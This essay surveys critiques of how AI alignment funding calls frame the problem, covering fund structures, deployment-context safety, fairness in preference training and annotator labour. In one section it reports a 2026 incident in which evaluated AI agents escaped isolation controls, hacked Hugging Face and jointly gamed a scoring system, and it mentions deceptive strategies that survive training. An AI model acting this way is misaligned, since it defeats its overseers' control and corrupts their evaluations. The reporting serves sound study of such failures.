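# Sociotechnical and AI-ethics critiques of how alignment funding calls frame the problem

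## What alignment funding calls are, and the objection to them

A funding call is a published invitation to propose research. The funder, which may be a government body, a foundation or a company, describes a problem and states which projects it will consider, who may apply and how it will choose among the proposals. Several funders of research on artificial intelligence (AI) now issue calls on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend, or what is good for people. Scholars who study the social effects of AI have objected to how alignment researchers and their funders frame the problem. They argue that alignment research focuses on dangerous model behaviour and neglects unfair outcomes, the workers on whom training depends, and the power of the companies and states that build and deploy the technology.

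### The parts of a call

One example is the Alignment Project, a fund that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025) opened in July 2025 with £15 million and a coalition of public, philanthropic and corporate partners. In its official notice, *The Alignment Project*, AISI defined alignment as "developing AI systems that operate according to our goals, without unintended or harmful behaviours", and warned that current methods of training and control would probably not be enough for later systems. This wording matters because reviewers judge a proposal's relevance against the fund's objectives.

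The next part of a call is the scope clause, which separates eligible subjects from ineligible ones. AISI's guide for applicants, *How to apply*, says in one sentence that the fund pays for research that "contributes to AI alignment and control", and a list of priority research areas gives the detail. Applicants who were unsure of their fit could apply anyway and let AISI decide. Open Philanthropy, a philanthropic funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, named 21 research areas in its *Request for Proposals* (2025) on technical AI safety. It starred eight favourites and marked three with a dagger to show that it would set a high bar for them, so a topic could be in scope and still stand little chance. It also expected to fund some work outside all 21. Its companion guide, *TAIS RFP* (2025), describes each area at length and adds example projects, which are not binding but show applicants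 what the evaluators have in mind.

Funding calls differ in who can apply. AISI's guide invited researchers from anywhere in the world, including independent teams. But in *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), AISI required the lead applicant to have an employment contract with a host organisation for the length of the grant, so most PhD students could join a project but not lead one. Open Philanthropy let graduate students apply.

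The Alignment Project selected proposals in two stages. Applicants first sent a short expression of interest. AISI assigned experts, called Research Sponsors, to review it according to their subject. They judged relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and team capacity, and a proposal had to pass on all five. Shortlisted applicants then spent some weeks improving a full proposal with a sponsor's help. A panel independent of the sponsors assessed the full proposal, and a Selection Board Panel made the decision. AISI also let each funder in the coalition score applications by its own criteria.

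Other funders select applications differently. The UK AI Safety Institute's *Systemic Safety Grants* notice, which covered about 20 grants on society's resilience to AI risks, set out a peer review and sift, followed by an expert panel. Open Philanthropy first asked for 300 words, and expected to decide on small grants after some further information and a short video call. The AI company Thinking Machines, in *Safety Research Grants*, asked for a one-page summary and promised a review within a week of the deadline.

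The awards come last. On its later page for *The Alignment Project*, AISI reported more than £27 million for over 60 projects, well above the sum it announced at launch.

### Alignment, AI ethics and the sociotechnical approach

Funders mean different things by alignment. AISI wrote of "our goals", while Open Philanthropy wrote of the risk that AI systems "might pursue goals that no one gave them" and harm people in the process. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, uses the philosopher Iason Gabriel's distinction between five possible targets: instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values. The choice affects what a call has to cover. An engineer can test whether a model followed an instruction without asking whether anyone else would have objected to it, but a test against values can hardly avoid that question. Alignment also has no settled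 definition. Valenzuela and Harding (2024), in *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*, report that several speakers at a Stanford meeting in November 2023 stressed this, and *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) makes the same complaint about "value alignment".

AI ethics is the research community concerned mainly with fairness, accountability and the social harms of AI systems. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) contrasts how safety and ethics researchers explain failure. Safety researchers often blame a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers blame arrangements of people and technology that reproduce old inequities, and ask whose interests the objective represents. The contrast is useful but easy to exaggerate. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, call the picture of two opposed camps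 a caricature because the groups overlap, disagree among themselves and support many of the same policies.

A sociotechnical approach studies a technology together with the people and institutions that build it, use it and live with its effects. Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* emphasises the social, cultural and political realities that influence how well an AI system works and how it affects the public. The term is not a synonym for AI ethics. *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* proposes extending safety research itself in this direction. The philosopher Seth Lazar, who helped organise the Stanford workshop, called there for deep technical work combined with an equally robust understanding of incentives and power.

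### Four claims

The objection consists of four claims about alignment calls: that they locate the problem in the model, omit fairness, omit labour, and omit institutional power. Each claim can be true or false independently of the others.

The claim about location disputes that alignment is a model property, meaning a feature that a model has whatever the setting in which people use it. Großmann writes that "alignment is typically framed as a property of individual AI systems", and he thinks this framing fails because well-behaved systems can still produce bad results together, through competition, feedback loops and the responses of institutions. On this view, a funder who pays only for better models leaves out the deployment context, meaning the users, organisation, rules and infrastructure around a model in use. Lazar and Alondra Nelson argued along these lines in *Science* in 2023, in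 *AI safety on whose terms?*. Großmann does not say that all alignment research is framed this way. He also describes research on whole populations of interacting agents, and he wants technical alignment to complement political and institutional measures.

Fairness, the question of who gains and who loses, enters alignment research through one of the field's standard methods, reinforcement learning from human feedback. Researchers collect people's preferences between a model's outputs, train a second model to predict those preferences, and use the predictions to adjust the first. Valenzuela and Harding note that if the people asked do not represent the population, the method can make a model less useful for underrepresented groups and may compound the model's existing biases. Nahema Marchal and Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind presented a study at the workshop in which focus groups from four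 marginalised groups in the United States discussed how a model should behave. The resulting rules differed in important ways from those that developers had written. Fairness is thus a possible subject for alignment research, and a funder cannot justify leaving it out simply by saying that it belongs to another field.

The same method depends on annotation labour, the paid work of labelling data and rating outputs. A funder could support a dozen projects on making better use of human ratings without anyone asking who the raters are, what they earn or what they have to read. Marie-Therese Png of Oxford argued more broadly at Stanford that concentrated corporate and political power lets AI developers use cheap labour from the Global South, and that safety frameworks should account for this exploitation. Her remarks covered AI supply chains in general, so they support the claim about annotation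 only indirectly.

Institutional power is the ability of companies, states and funders to decide what people build, study and deploy, and who bears the burdens. Png argued that power shapes even the definition of a risk. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* quotes a critic named Dai, who argues that financial incentives often turn alignment work into "product development in disguise". A funding call that treats developers as neutral parties who implement technical fixes would not address this concern.

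All of these writers address a field, its methods or its companies. Finding out whether a given call has the same gaps requires checking its wording and the list of awards.

### Description, prescription and authority

Each of the four claims also has a descriptive form (the funder left this out) and a normative form (the funder should not have left it out), which need different evidence. Behind both forms there is often a complaint that the wrong people have the authority to decide.

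The descriptive claim is the easiest to check. In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff offer some support for it at the level of a whole sector, calling the sector's efforts "unusually focused on technical, rather than social issues". They also record that the sector pushes for regulation, independent auditing and export controls, so much of what these donors support is technical, but not all of it.

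The normative claim needs a premise about what an alignment funder is for. The premise could be that fairness and decent work matter in their own right, or that safety research fails by its own standard without them. Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT made the second kind of argument at the Stanford workshop, based on a result he had proved with Simon Zhuang. Suppose an agent cares about several independent features of the world, but an optimiser pursues a proxy goal that includes only some of them. Under mild assumptions, continued optimisation leads to states that are arbitrarily bad for the agent, because the optimiser sacrifices the missing features to get more of the included ones. The same mathematics applies if each feature stands for what a different person cares about, so a person whose concern the designers ignored ends up worse off, rather than merely missing the benefits.

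Some in the audience doubted how far this applies to real systems, since the conclusion may not follow if the features depend on one another. Even if it does apply, it shows only that somebody should attend to the people left out, not that an alignment funder should pay for the work. A funder can answer that others already pay for it.

Shazeda Ahmed and her co-authors argue in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* that AI safety is a single community with shared values and ways of producing knowledge, sustained by forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. They attribute its growing influence partly to donors' grants. Bristow and colleagues report a sharper complaint from the ethics side, that a homogeneous and privileged group mistakes its own priorities for humanity's, and that funding work on extreme risks diverts money from addressing present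 harms. Some alignment researchers dispute that this imbalance in resources exists.

Open Philanthropy conceded a small part of the point about authority when it told applicants that its research areas were "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with" and were not an objective ranking. Choosing familiar topics is practical, since evaluators judge unfamiliar work badly, but it also means that the choice of evaluators shapes the scope. Adding fairness to the list would not satisfy a critic whose objection is about who chooses the topics, and a panel with every discipline on it might still vote for a narrow technical programme.

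### Five questions for any call

The objection becomes easier to test when a reader puts the same five questions to each call:

1. What is the unit of analysis? It may be a model, a product in use, an organisation or a society. Open Philanthropy required projects to study large language models, the systems behind chatbots, or to offer insights that could plausibly transfer to them.
2. What does the funder exclude in words? A stated exclusion is stronger evidence than silence. AISI told applicants to the Alignment Project that non-technical work, such as policy studies, was welcome if it fitted the fund's priorities, and that data privacy was relevant if linked to safety and security risks. It excluded neither subject and gave neither a standing of its own.
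3. Who may apply? A rule about employment contracts can shut out an unaffiliated scholar whatever the scope clause permits.
4. Who decides? The answer includes the reviewers, their employers, and any company with a say. Anthropic, which develops AI models, belonged to the Alignment Project's coalition from the launch.
5. What did the funder pay for? Only the awards can answer this.

The projects a call funds may differ from those its text describes for ordinary reasons. Open Philanthropy said in advance that it would fund some projects outside its categories. AISI's sponsors helped applicants reshape their proposals between the two stages, and the fund paid out far more than it had announced. Applicants also select themselves. A sociologist who reads a problem statement about misaligned systems may never apply, and her subject will then be missing from the awards even though no reviewer turned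 it down. Without figures on applications, a reader cannot tell from a list of awards whether a missing subject was rejected or never proposed.

A single call is even weaker evidence of what a funder supports overall. Funders split their money by subject, and they may exclude a topic from one call because another covers it. AISI's *Grants* page lists a Challenge Fund for security research and a separate programme on systemic safety, meaning the protection of societal systems and infrastructure from the risks of AI deployment. AISI's guidance for the systemic safety programme excluded fine-tuning models for factual accuracy, which is the opposite of the omission critics complain about. Someone who read only that guidance might conclude that AISI had no interest in models.

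Open Philanthropy likewise directed proposals that did not fit its technical call to one on AI governance. But the governance call, *Request for proposals*, also has a section on ineligible subjects, so a topic can fit neither call. To show that a funder neglects labour or fairness altogether, a critic would need to examine all of its calls, the amounts they offered, and the grants it made without any call.

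## The argument that safety depends on deployment as well as the model

Critics who say that alignment funders look for the problem in the model draw on the argument that nobody can tell whether a technology will be safe or fair in use by examining the technology alone. This argument began outside alignment research. Safety engineers developed one version for aircraft and other machines that software helps to control, and scholars of fair machine learning developed another for courts and employers.

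### Guarantees that stop at the model

*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) examines research that tries to build fairness into algorithms. Researchers in that field usually choose a mathematical definition of fairness, then adjust the data or the model until the outputs satisfy it. The paper describes five traps in this approach. The first, the framing trap, is failing to model the whole system in which fairness is supposed to hold.

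Their example is software that estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court hearing. Its developer might guarantee that racial disparities will stay below a certain figure if the court uses set thresholds for low, medium and high risk. But the software only produces a score, and a judge decides whether to release the defendant, set bail or order detention. If the judge follows the score only some of the time, the thresholds in effect are no longer the ones the developer assumed, and the guarantee weakens. If the judge also overrides the score more often for one group than for another, the guarantee may not hold at all, even though the software works exactly as it did in testing.

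The second trap, portability, is especially relevant to general-purpose models. Computer scientists value code that works anywhere, so they tend to leave out the local facts that a fair result depends on. Selbst and colleagues point out that even two courts can differ enough that a tool suits one but not the other.

The argument about fairness does not automatically extend to safety. Fairness compares how people are treated, so a model can hardly have it in isolation, whereas a machine that never does anything dangerous seems safe anywhere. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, responds with lessons from Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety, the branch of engineering that manages hazards across a whole system. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) notes that her definition of the discipline includes management procedures, alongside analysis and design,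 among the means of controlling a hazard.

Leveson's first lesson is that high reliability is "neither necessary nor sufficient for safety". A component can meet its specification and still be unsafe if the specification is wrong. Leveson traced nearly all the serious software-related accidents of the previous twenty years to flawed requirements rather than coding errors. A system can also be safe with an unreliable component if other parts catch its failures before anyone gets hurt. Dobbe therefore wants analysts to expect models to fail and to examine what happens next. The person or system controlling a process needs a way to act, a way to observe the results, an adequate picture of how the process works, and goals that include safety limits.

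Two of Dobbe's cases show how this applies to AI, and in both the technology was partly at fault. In 2016 a Tesla on its "Autopilot" setting hit a truck in Florida, and the Tesla's driver died. US investigators found that the car's design let drivers stop paying attention for long periods, and that its automated system could not identify a truck crossing its path. Fixing only the vision system or only the drivers' inattention would have left the other problem in place.

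Dobbe's other case is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud, partly by relying on a risk classification system. Many families fell deep into debt and some lost their homes. Dobbe argues that the system's operators did not understand how a wrong classification affected a family, and had no safeguards that took those effects into account. But he also says that the algorithms discriminated by ethnicity and income, so while the scandal is strong evidence that institutions can magnify an error, it is poor evidence that the model would have been harmless if a better institution had used it.

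### What a model cannot see

Misuse is another reason to look beyond the model. In *AI safety is not a model property* (AI as Normal Technology, 2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that defences against misuse belong mainly where the attack arrives. Against phishing, for example, that means email scanners. A phishing email can read like any ordinary message about an urgent deadline. The harmful part is the web page or attachment it leads to, which the model writing the email has no access to. Better alignment would not help, because the model would still lack the information it needs to decide whether to write the email. A developer could reliably prevent the misuse only by making the model refuse to write emails.

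Narayanan and Kapoor say that their essay is mainly about misuse and that its reasoning applies less strongly to accidents and bias. They exclude over-reliance on flawed legal or medical advice, a problem for which they say studying models makes sense. They also accept that a model should refuse some requests in every setting, such as requests for sexual images of children. A direct reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its deployment context. Since Narayanan and Kapoor deny that aligning models is useless, the two essays' positions are closer than their titles suggest.

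The phishing argument also depends on how much context the model has. An assistant that can open the linked page or read the user's earlier messages has more information than a chatbot that receives a single request. This context reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it, because an attacker can divide the work among several requests. Großmann cites research showing that a user can combine individually safe answers into harmful information.

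### Testing the model, the user and the institution

If the setting helps to decide whether a capability causes harm, researchers need some way to test the setting. Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, propose evaluating AI at three layers:

- Capability: what the model and its components do, including how often it makes factual errors and whether it performs worse in some languages.
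- Human interaction: what happens to people who use the system, including whether they rely on it too much and whether it works equally well for different groups.
- Systemic impact: how widespread use affects institutions, the economy and the environment.

For example, a capability test can measure how often a model produces false information. Whether anyone believes it depends on who is reading, for what purpose, and how clearly the application labels its output, so researchers have to study users. Whether it damages public knowledge depends on factors such as the strength of fact-checking institutions. Weidinger and colleagues call capability evaluation "critical, but insufficient". They do not rank these three layers of evaluation or require researchers to finish one before starting another.

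Weidinger and her colleagues at Google DeepMind also surveyed the evaluations of generative AI that they and their reviewers knew of up to October 2023. Most tested capabilities, and few studied users or wider systems. They suggest that developers contributed to this pattern by publishing mainly capability results when they launched models. They do not claim that the survey was complete, and its figures are now three years old. The survey supports the critics' description of safety testing in 2023, but it did not examine what alignment funders paid for. The framework has reached at least one funder, since AISI cited both Weidinger and Dobbe in its call on systemic safety.

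A set of tests does not determine who must act on the results, a question Lazar and Nelson take up in their *Science* article. According to Data & Society's summary, they consider the prevailing technical agenda insufficient for deciding how to hold AI companies accountable and how to govern the technology. In *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, Lazar says they are criticising a narrow technical approach, so their criticism leaves room for technical work within a broader approach.

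Großmann claims that systems that behave well individually can produce bad results together, which would remain a problem even if the technical work succeeded. In one study he cites, each agent had its own default opinion, but pressure to conform pushed the population towards the opposite view. In another, organisations of several agents met business goals better than single agents but did worse on ethical criteria. He concedes that none of these studies showed that the individual agents were perfectly aligned, so flaws in those agents may have caused some of the failures.

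His example of predictive policing avoids that difficulty. When a model sends more police to a district, they observe more crime there, and the new records lead the model to send even more. According to research he cites, this loop can escalate even if the police record crime accurately wherever they go. Each recommendation may look reasonable given the data, but the harm comes from feeding the model records that its earlier recommendations helped produce.

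### An invented case: a council's benefits assistant

Suppose a council buys an AI assistant that drafts answers to residents' questions about benefits. The supplier tests it for accuracy, abusive language and leaks of personal data, and it passes all three. It handles 20,000 enquiries a year and gets 3% of them, or 600, wrong. At first, advisers check every draft and catch 80% of the errors. The other 120 reach residents, half of whom get the mistake corrected on appeal. That leaves 60 people a year with a lasting loss.

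The assistant seems to work, so the council cuts advisers' posts. Those who remain have no time to check drafts and approve most of them unread, and they now catch only 20% of the errors. The council also closes its appeals desk, and many residents miss the deadline for a challenge because they do not realise that the advice was wrong. Appeals now correct one mistake in ten. The calculation is the same as before:

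lasting errors = enquiries × error rate × share advisers miss × share appeals fail to correct

| Arrangement | Wrong drafts | Errors reaching residents | Lasting errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original staffing and appeals | 600 | 120 | 60 |
| After the cuts | 600 | 480 | 432 |
| After the cuts, with half the error rate | 300 | 240 | 216 |
| Original staffing and appeals, with half the error rate | 300 | 60 | 30 |

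Lasting errors rise sevenfold after the cuts, although the model has not changed and the supplier's tests would give the same result as before. This trend could have been predicted from the work Dobbe cites, in which the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen found that defences tend to decay when an organisation is under pressure to save money.

Researchers on a model-level project would investigate why the assistant gets answers wrong. They might find that it guesses when a resident leaves out a relevant fact, and train it to ask instead. They could also test it separately on unusual households, because a 3% average can hide a much higher error rate among, say, carers with irregular earnings. If they halved the error rate, 216 people would still lose out each year under the reduced staffing, but every other council with the same assistant would benefit too.

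A deployment-level project would study the advisers and the appeals process. Researchers could observe how advisers treat drafts under different workloads. The council could then limit cases per adviser, tell residents when an assistant drafted their advice, and reopen a route for challenges. Dobbe lists similar measures, including reporting systems and designs that let an operator notice and reverse a mistake in time. If these measures restored the original rates, lasting errors would fall back to 60. But the assistant would still produce 600 wrong drafts a year, and the project's findings might not hold in a council with different staff.

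Because the factors multiply, a large enough improvement in one can make up for a decline in another. With the reduced staffing, the model's error rate would have to fall from 3% to about 0.4% to bring lasting errors back to 60. This calculation assumes the factors are independent, which they probably are not. Advisers who rarely find a mistake may stop looking, so a better model could lower the share of errors they catch.

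Some harms do not appear in the calculation. For example, a resident might ask about help with rent and receive a correct answer, but never learn that she could also claim support as a carer, which an adviser would have raised in conversation. A test that compares answers with questions would record no error. The council could design a new test for this omission, but only after someone had studied how advisers helped people before it introduced the assistant.

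### What travels with the model

The council's assistant has the right goal, giving correct advice, but makes mistakes. Alignment researchers worry more about systems that pursue the wrong goal. Suppose the supplier had trained the assistant on residents' satisfaction ratings, and it had learned to reassure people instead of informing them. It might tell residents with good grounds for an appeal that they don't need one. Reopening the appeals desk would then help only the people who ignored the advice. Each council that bought the model might see a few odd answers and blame its own procedures, although the fault was in the model.

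This is a serious reply to the critics because it identifies a cause of harm that can move with a model from one setting to another. Großmann himself reviews evidence for it. In goal misgeneralisation, a model acts competently in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal. Other experiments found that deceptive strategies can survive several kinds of further training, including training on deliberately difficult cases. A model may have such a tendency but show it only under certain conditions, so testing in one setting may miss it. The reply therefore supports both research on models and tests in varied settings.

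The second part of the reply concerns definitions. In 2018, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed that an AI system is aligned with its operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants, which is now known as intent alignment. A system can meet this standard and still misunderstand the operator, lack knowledge, or serve someone whose aims are bad. Christiano chose this narrow meaning because he thought a broader one would include many less urgent problems that probably called for different techniques. On his definition, the council's original assistant could be aligned in every row of the table, even though residents lost money.

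Großmann's paper unintentionally supports this approach. He warns that if people treat any harmful outcome as proof of misalignment, the word becomes an untestable, catch-all explanation for failure. He wants researchers to fix the target in advance, which is easier with a narrow definition. The drawback is that someone may solve the narrow problem and treat the result as proof of safety. Großmann quotes a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that warns of extinction from AI, that development should stop until "the alignment problem has been solved". He objects that this treats alignment as something to solve once and for all.

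In his talk *Sociotechnical AI safety*, David Krueger of the University of Cambridge doubts that aligning a powerful system with either its developer or its users would be enough. Alignment with the developer could concentrate power to an extreme degree, while alignment with users could lead to something like anarchy. Intent alignment deliberately leaves open whose intentions the system should follow, so someone has to decide that separately.

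### The Hugging Face incident

An incident in July 2026 offers a test of both positions. OpenAI was running internal evaluations of its models' cybersecurity skills. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around controls meant to isolate them from the internet, then compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

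Some of the findings concern the behaviour of the agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with some independence. OpenAI described the agents' actions as misaligned with the goals of the tasks it had assigned, and asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. They found that agents worked together over several days to make the evaluation's scoring system accept cheating (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). The wider activity that the investigators examined involved about 1,200 agents. Großmann notes that METR called the event a "misalignment incident", and that agents continued even though their written reasoning identified the attack as outside the intended scope.

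OpenAI had been running the models with reduced safeguards, and its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that its production guardrails would have detected the incident as unsafe. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the behaviour had emerged in the research environment more than two months earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. Better training might have prevented the behaviour, but it would not have changed how the company responded to warnings.

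The effects of the model and its deployment are hard to separate. In a passage that Großmann quotes, one agent justified continuing by saying that the task was impossible and its peers were already doing it. Both reasons concern the setting, since OpenAI had set the task and its controls had failed to keep the agents apart. But a model with a firmer tendency to stay within its instructions would have stopped and reported that it could not finish, so the passage is also evidence about the model. The attack probably required both a model inclined to exceed its instructions and a setting that let it do so.

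CyberScoop reports that OpenAI similarly concluded that alignment had failed as much as security had. OpenAI's technical report lists four areas for improvement: the security of research infrastructure, monitoring of the models' written reasoning, alignment in training and evaluation, and incident response. Only the alignment work aims to change what the models tend to do.

The public has better independent evidence about the agents than about OpenAI. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company asked METR and Redwood to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. The warning signs came before that period, so outsiders depend largely on OpenAI's account of why nobody acted on them.

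Incidents elsewhere suggest that the tendency is not limited to one company. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Anthropic had described similar cases and that METR had documented dozens more across all the major AI companies. Mistakes by OpenAI's managers cannot explain the cases at other companies. But the companies may train and test their models in similar ways, so the pattern does not show how much of the behaviour comes from the models and how much from shared conditions. METR asked companies to investigate what "motives" drove the behaviour and how training and deployment conditions produced them.

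### From insufficient to misdirected

The incident and the invented case both support the claim that work on models is not enough, because the overworked advisers and the ignored warnings lay outside the model. A critic who calls model work misdirected makes a stronger claim and must show either that this work does harm or that the same money would do more good elsewhere.

In *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge*, Stephen Casper comes close to the first option, judging that many of the safety community's investments, including some in alignment algorithms, have been "doubtfully net-positive for safety at best". Krueger describes one way this could happen. Nobody has much reason to deploy a badly aligned system, but as alignment improves, the system becomes useful while still making mistakes. Companies may then use it in more places, and total harm could rise even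 as each use becomes safer. The council that cut its staff because the assistant worked well followed this pattern. Whether the pattern is common is an empirical question, and the answer depends partly on how far institutions adapt.

Most of the other writers stop short of this claim. Selbst and colleagues call most individual contributions to fair machine learning "excellent on their own terms". Großmann calls the pursuit of alignment misguided in his abstract, but he grants in his conclusion that alignment research has value and that much of it gives useful insight into how models fail. Krueger and Victoria Krakovna helped write *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety*, and Krakovna has also worked on designing agents that avoid harmful side effects.

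As for the second option, none of these works compares what an extra pound would achieve in a laboratory and in a benefits office. Without that comparison, the argument from deployment gives a funder no reason to stop paying for research on models. It is still a reason not to present that research as enough to make AI safe, and to find out whether anyone is paying for the other work that safety requires.

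## Fairness, labour and institutional power as missing problems

Research on deployment can be as narrow as research on models. A funder could pay for careful studies of how a council's advisers check an AI assistant's drafts without learning which residents got most of the wrong advice, what the people who rated the training data earned, or who decided to buy the assistant. Critics treat these questions of fairness, labour and institutional power as omissions in their own right. The evidence is strongest for fairness and weakest for labour. The writing on institutional power mixes findings about money with guesses about what people want.

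### Whose values, and whose errors

To cover fairness, a funder would have to invite research on whose judgements a system learns from, what happens when those people disagree, and whether the finished system fails some groups more often than others.

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* measures how alignment researchers handle the question of whose values count. The reviewers began with four influential papers on training models with human feedback, found 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited them, and kept 94 in which values were a central concern. Two people read each paper and answered 13 questions about it. Some of the results were:

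| Finding | Share of papers | How often readers agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Names no specific group whose values a model should follow | 91% | 80% |
| Treats values as measurable | 90% | 89% |
| Uses preferences as a stand-in for values | 82% | 86% |
| Neither defines nor describes values | 79% | 75% |
| Treats values as fixed | 53% | 51% |

The review reports overall agreement between readers of around 85%, but its rates for individual questions average about 70%. Readers had three possible answers to each question and agreed only half the time on whether a paper treated values as fixed, so the finding on that question is weak. The finding that papers rely on preferences is better supported, but the choice of starting papers made it likely, since all four helped establish methods that learn from human preferences. The sample also provides little evidence about other alignment research, such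 as attempts to interpret a model's internal workings.

An invented example shows why the reliance on preferences worries critics. Suppose a developer asks 100 people to choose between two answers to a question about looking after an elderly parent. Answer A recommends a care home, and answer B assumes that the family will provide the care. Ninety of the raters belong to a majority culture and ten to a minority, exactly as in the population. In the majority, 72 prefer A and 18 prefer B. In the minority, one prefers A and nine prefer B. Overall, 73% prefer A. A standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, converts that percentage into a difference between two scores:

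probability that a rater prefers A = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

For 73%, A scores about 1.0 higher than B. If the developer trains the model only to maximise this score, everyone gets answer A, including the minority, 90% of whom wanted B. Recruiting a more representative sample would not help, because this one was already representative. In practice, developers usually limit how far training can move a model from its starting point, so the model would still sometimes give answer B.

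*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) notes that people often present this kind of averaging as democratic, although it smooths over legitimate disagreements. Some developers have been open about the limits. The review quotes OpenAI researchers who wrote that they had aligned GPT-3 with the preferences of a specific group, mostly their own labellers and researchers, rather than with any broader idea of human values.

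Alignment researchers can reply that they already study whose values count. LaCroix describes several methods of pluralistic alignment, the attempt to represent conflicting values instead of merging them. In jury learning, researchers model the judgements of different evaluators separately. The Habermas Machine is meant to approximate a debate in which people put forward and revise competing views. Other researchers aim for a range of acceptable answers, which for the care question would mean offering both A and B. A funder who invites such work includes the question of whose values count.

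Critics doubt that this is enough. LaCroix expects companies to keep smoothing over disagreement unless institutions commit them to preserving it, because a single consistent style of answer is easier to sell and to deliver at scale. The reviewers go further, arguing that even pluralistic alignment depends on the idea, taken from economics, that people's choices reveal their values.

Pluralistic methods also do not address unequal treatment. Suppose the care assistant now offers both answers and everyone is happy with the mix. It could still misread questions from people writing in a second language and give them wrong advice about their entitlements 8% of the time, against 2% for everyone else. Both groups want correct advice, so no way of combining their preferences would reveal the gap. Researchers would have to compare error rates between groups, and someone would have to decide how large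 a gap is acceptable. Gathering the data for this also carries risks. LaCroix warns that attempts to make datasets more diverse can expose marginalised communities to surveillance and loss of privacy.

Equal error rates would not satisfy every critic. In the podcast interview *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), the sociologist Jenna Burrell says that researchers who study algorithmic fairness usually ask how to distribute a resource so that everyone gets a fair share. She thinks it is more important to ask when a machine may replace people's own decisions at all. A call for research on fairness metrics could leave that question out.

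The best defence of leaving fairness out is that a good alignment method should work for anyone's values. The reviewers quote a 2018 paper that described its approach as "agnostic to the ethical paradigm", provided that people could supply enough feedback. They also quote a 2023 paper that assumed researchers could prevent egregious catastrophes without first settling what human values are. The defence is plausible when the aim is to stop a model from deceiving its operators, which people with very different values could all support. It is less plausible for methods that train a model on contested judgements, because the choice of raters is part of the method.

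LaCroix adds that the two tasks may not be fully separable. Including more people's values makes the objective harder to specify, so a method that works for one group may fail when a developer tries to serve twenty groups. He predicts that alignment gets harder as systems become more general, are used in more settings and affect more kinds of people. He contrasts such systems with AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, which had a narrow, well-defined goal and few people with a direct stake in it. One success is weak evidence for a general rule, and LaCroix presents his prediction as a structural claim rather than a theorem.

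### The people who supply the feedback

Developers usually pay people to make comparisons like the one about elderly care. A funder that wanted to cover labour would have to invite research on these workers, their contractors and their working conditions, and on whether any of these affect the ratings. It would also have to cover workers whose jobs change when their employer starts using AI.

Critics agree that conditions for annotators are poor. In Hendrix's interview, Shazeda Ahmed recalled a talk in which the computer scientist Timnit Gebru described annotators as earning very little and seeing psychologically disturbing material. Time reports that Gebru's organisation, the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), studies the industry's dependence on poorly paid, precarious workers, many of them from the Global South. LaCroix describes underpaid and poorly trained labour, and an article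 in The Conversation lists exploitative labour practices among the problems that a focus on alignment misses. But Ahmed's account is second-hand, and neither LaCroix nor the article gives wages or compares employers. These accounts justify an investigation, but they do not show how common low pay is or which alignment projects depend on it.

Alignment papers also give little information about the people who rate outputs. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* reviewed 94 papers and found that only 29 gave the number of raters, which was usually below 100, though one project used 13,000. The review also states that 77% of the papers with human raters left the number out. Both figures cannot be right, because together they imply about 126 papers with human raters, more than the 94 reviewed. On either figure, most papers omit the number. The review's own 13 questions did not cover pay or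 working conditions, so critics of alignment research can overlook labour too.

How workers are paid to compare answers could affect alignment. Suppose a contractor pays 10p for each comparison between two long answers about tenancy law. A worker who spends three minutes reading both answers completes 20 comparisons an hour and earns £2. A worker who skims them in 30 seconds completes 120 and earns £12. The second worker is more likely to choose the answer that looks confident and well organised, and a model trained on those choices would learn to give confident, well-organised answers whether or not they were right. These figures are invented, but researchers could test the effect by paying one group by the hour and another per comparison.

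Methods meant to protect users can create difficult work. In the Overthink podcast interview *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed described companies paying people, often data workers, to write malicious prompts so that an automated system can learn to block similar ones. Such a prompt might ask a chatbot for help with arson.

Some researchers now avoid the issue by replacing human raters with other models, a trend the reviewers call "alignment without humans". Some papers they reviewed justify it by describing people as too expensive, too slow or unreliable about their own preferences. Automated ratings would spare workers from disturbing material but also end their income from the work. The reviewers worry most that automation could remove ways for people to contest the values built into a model.

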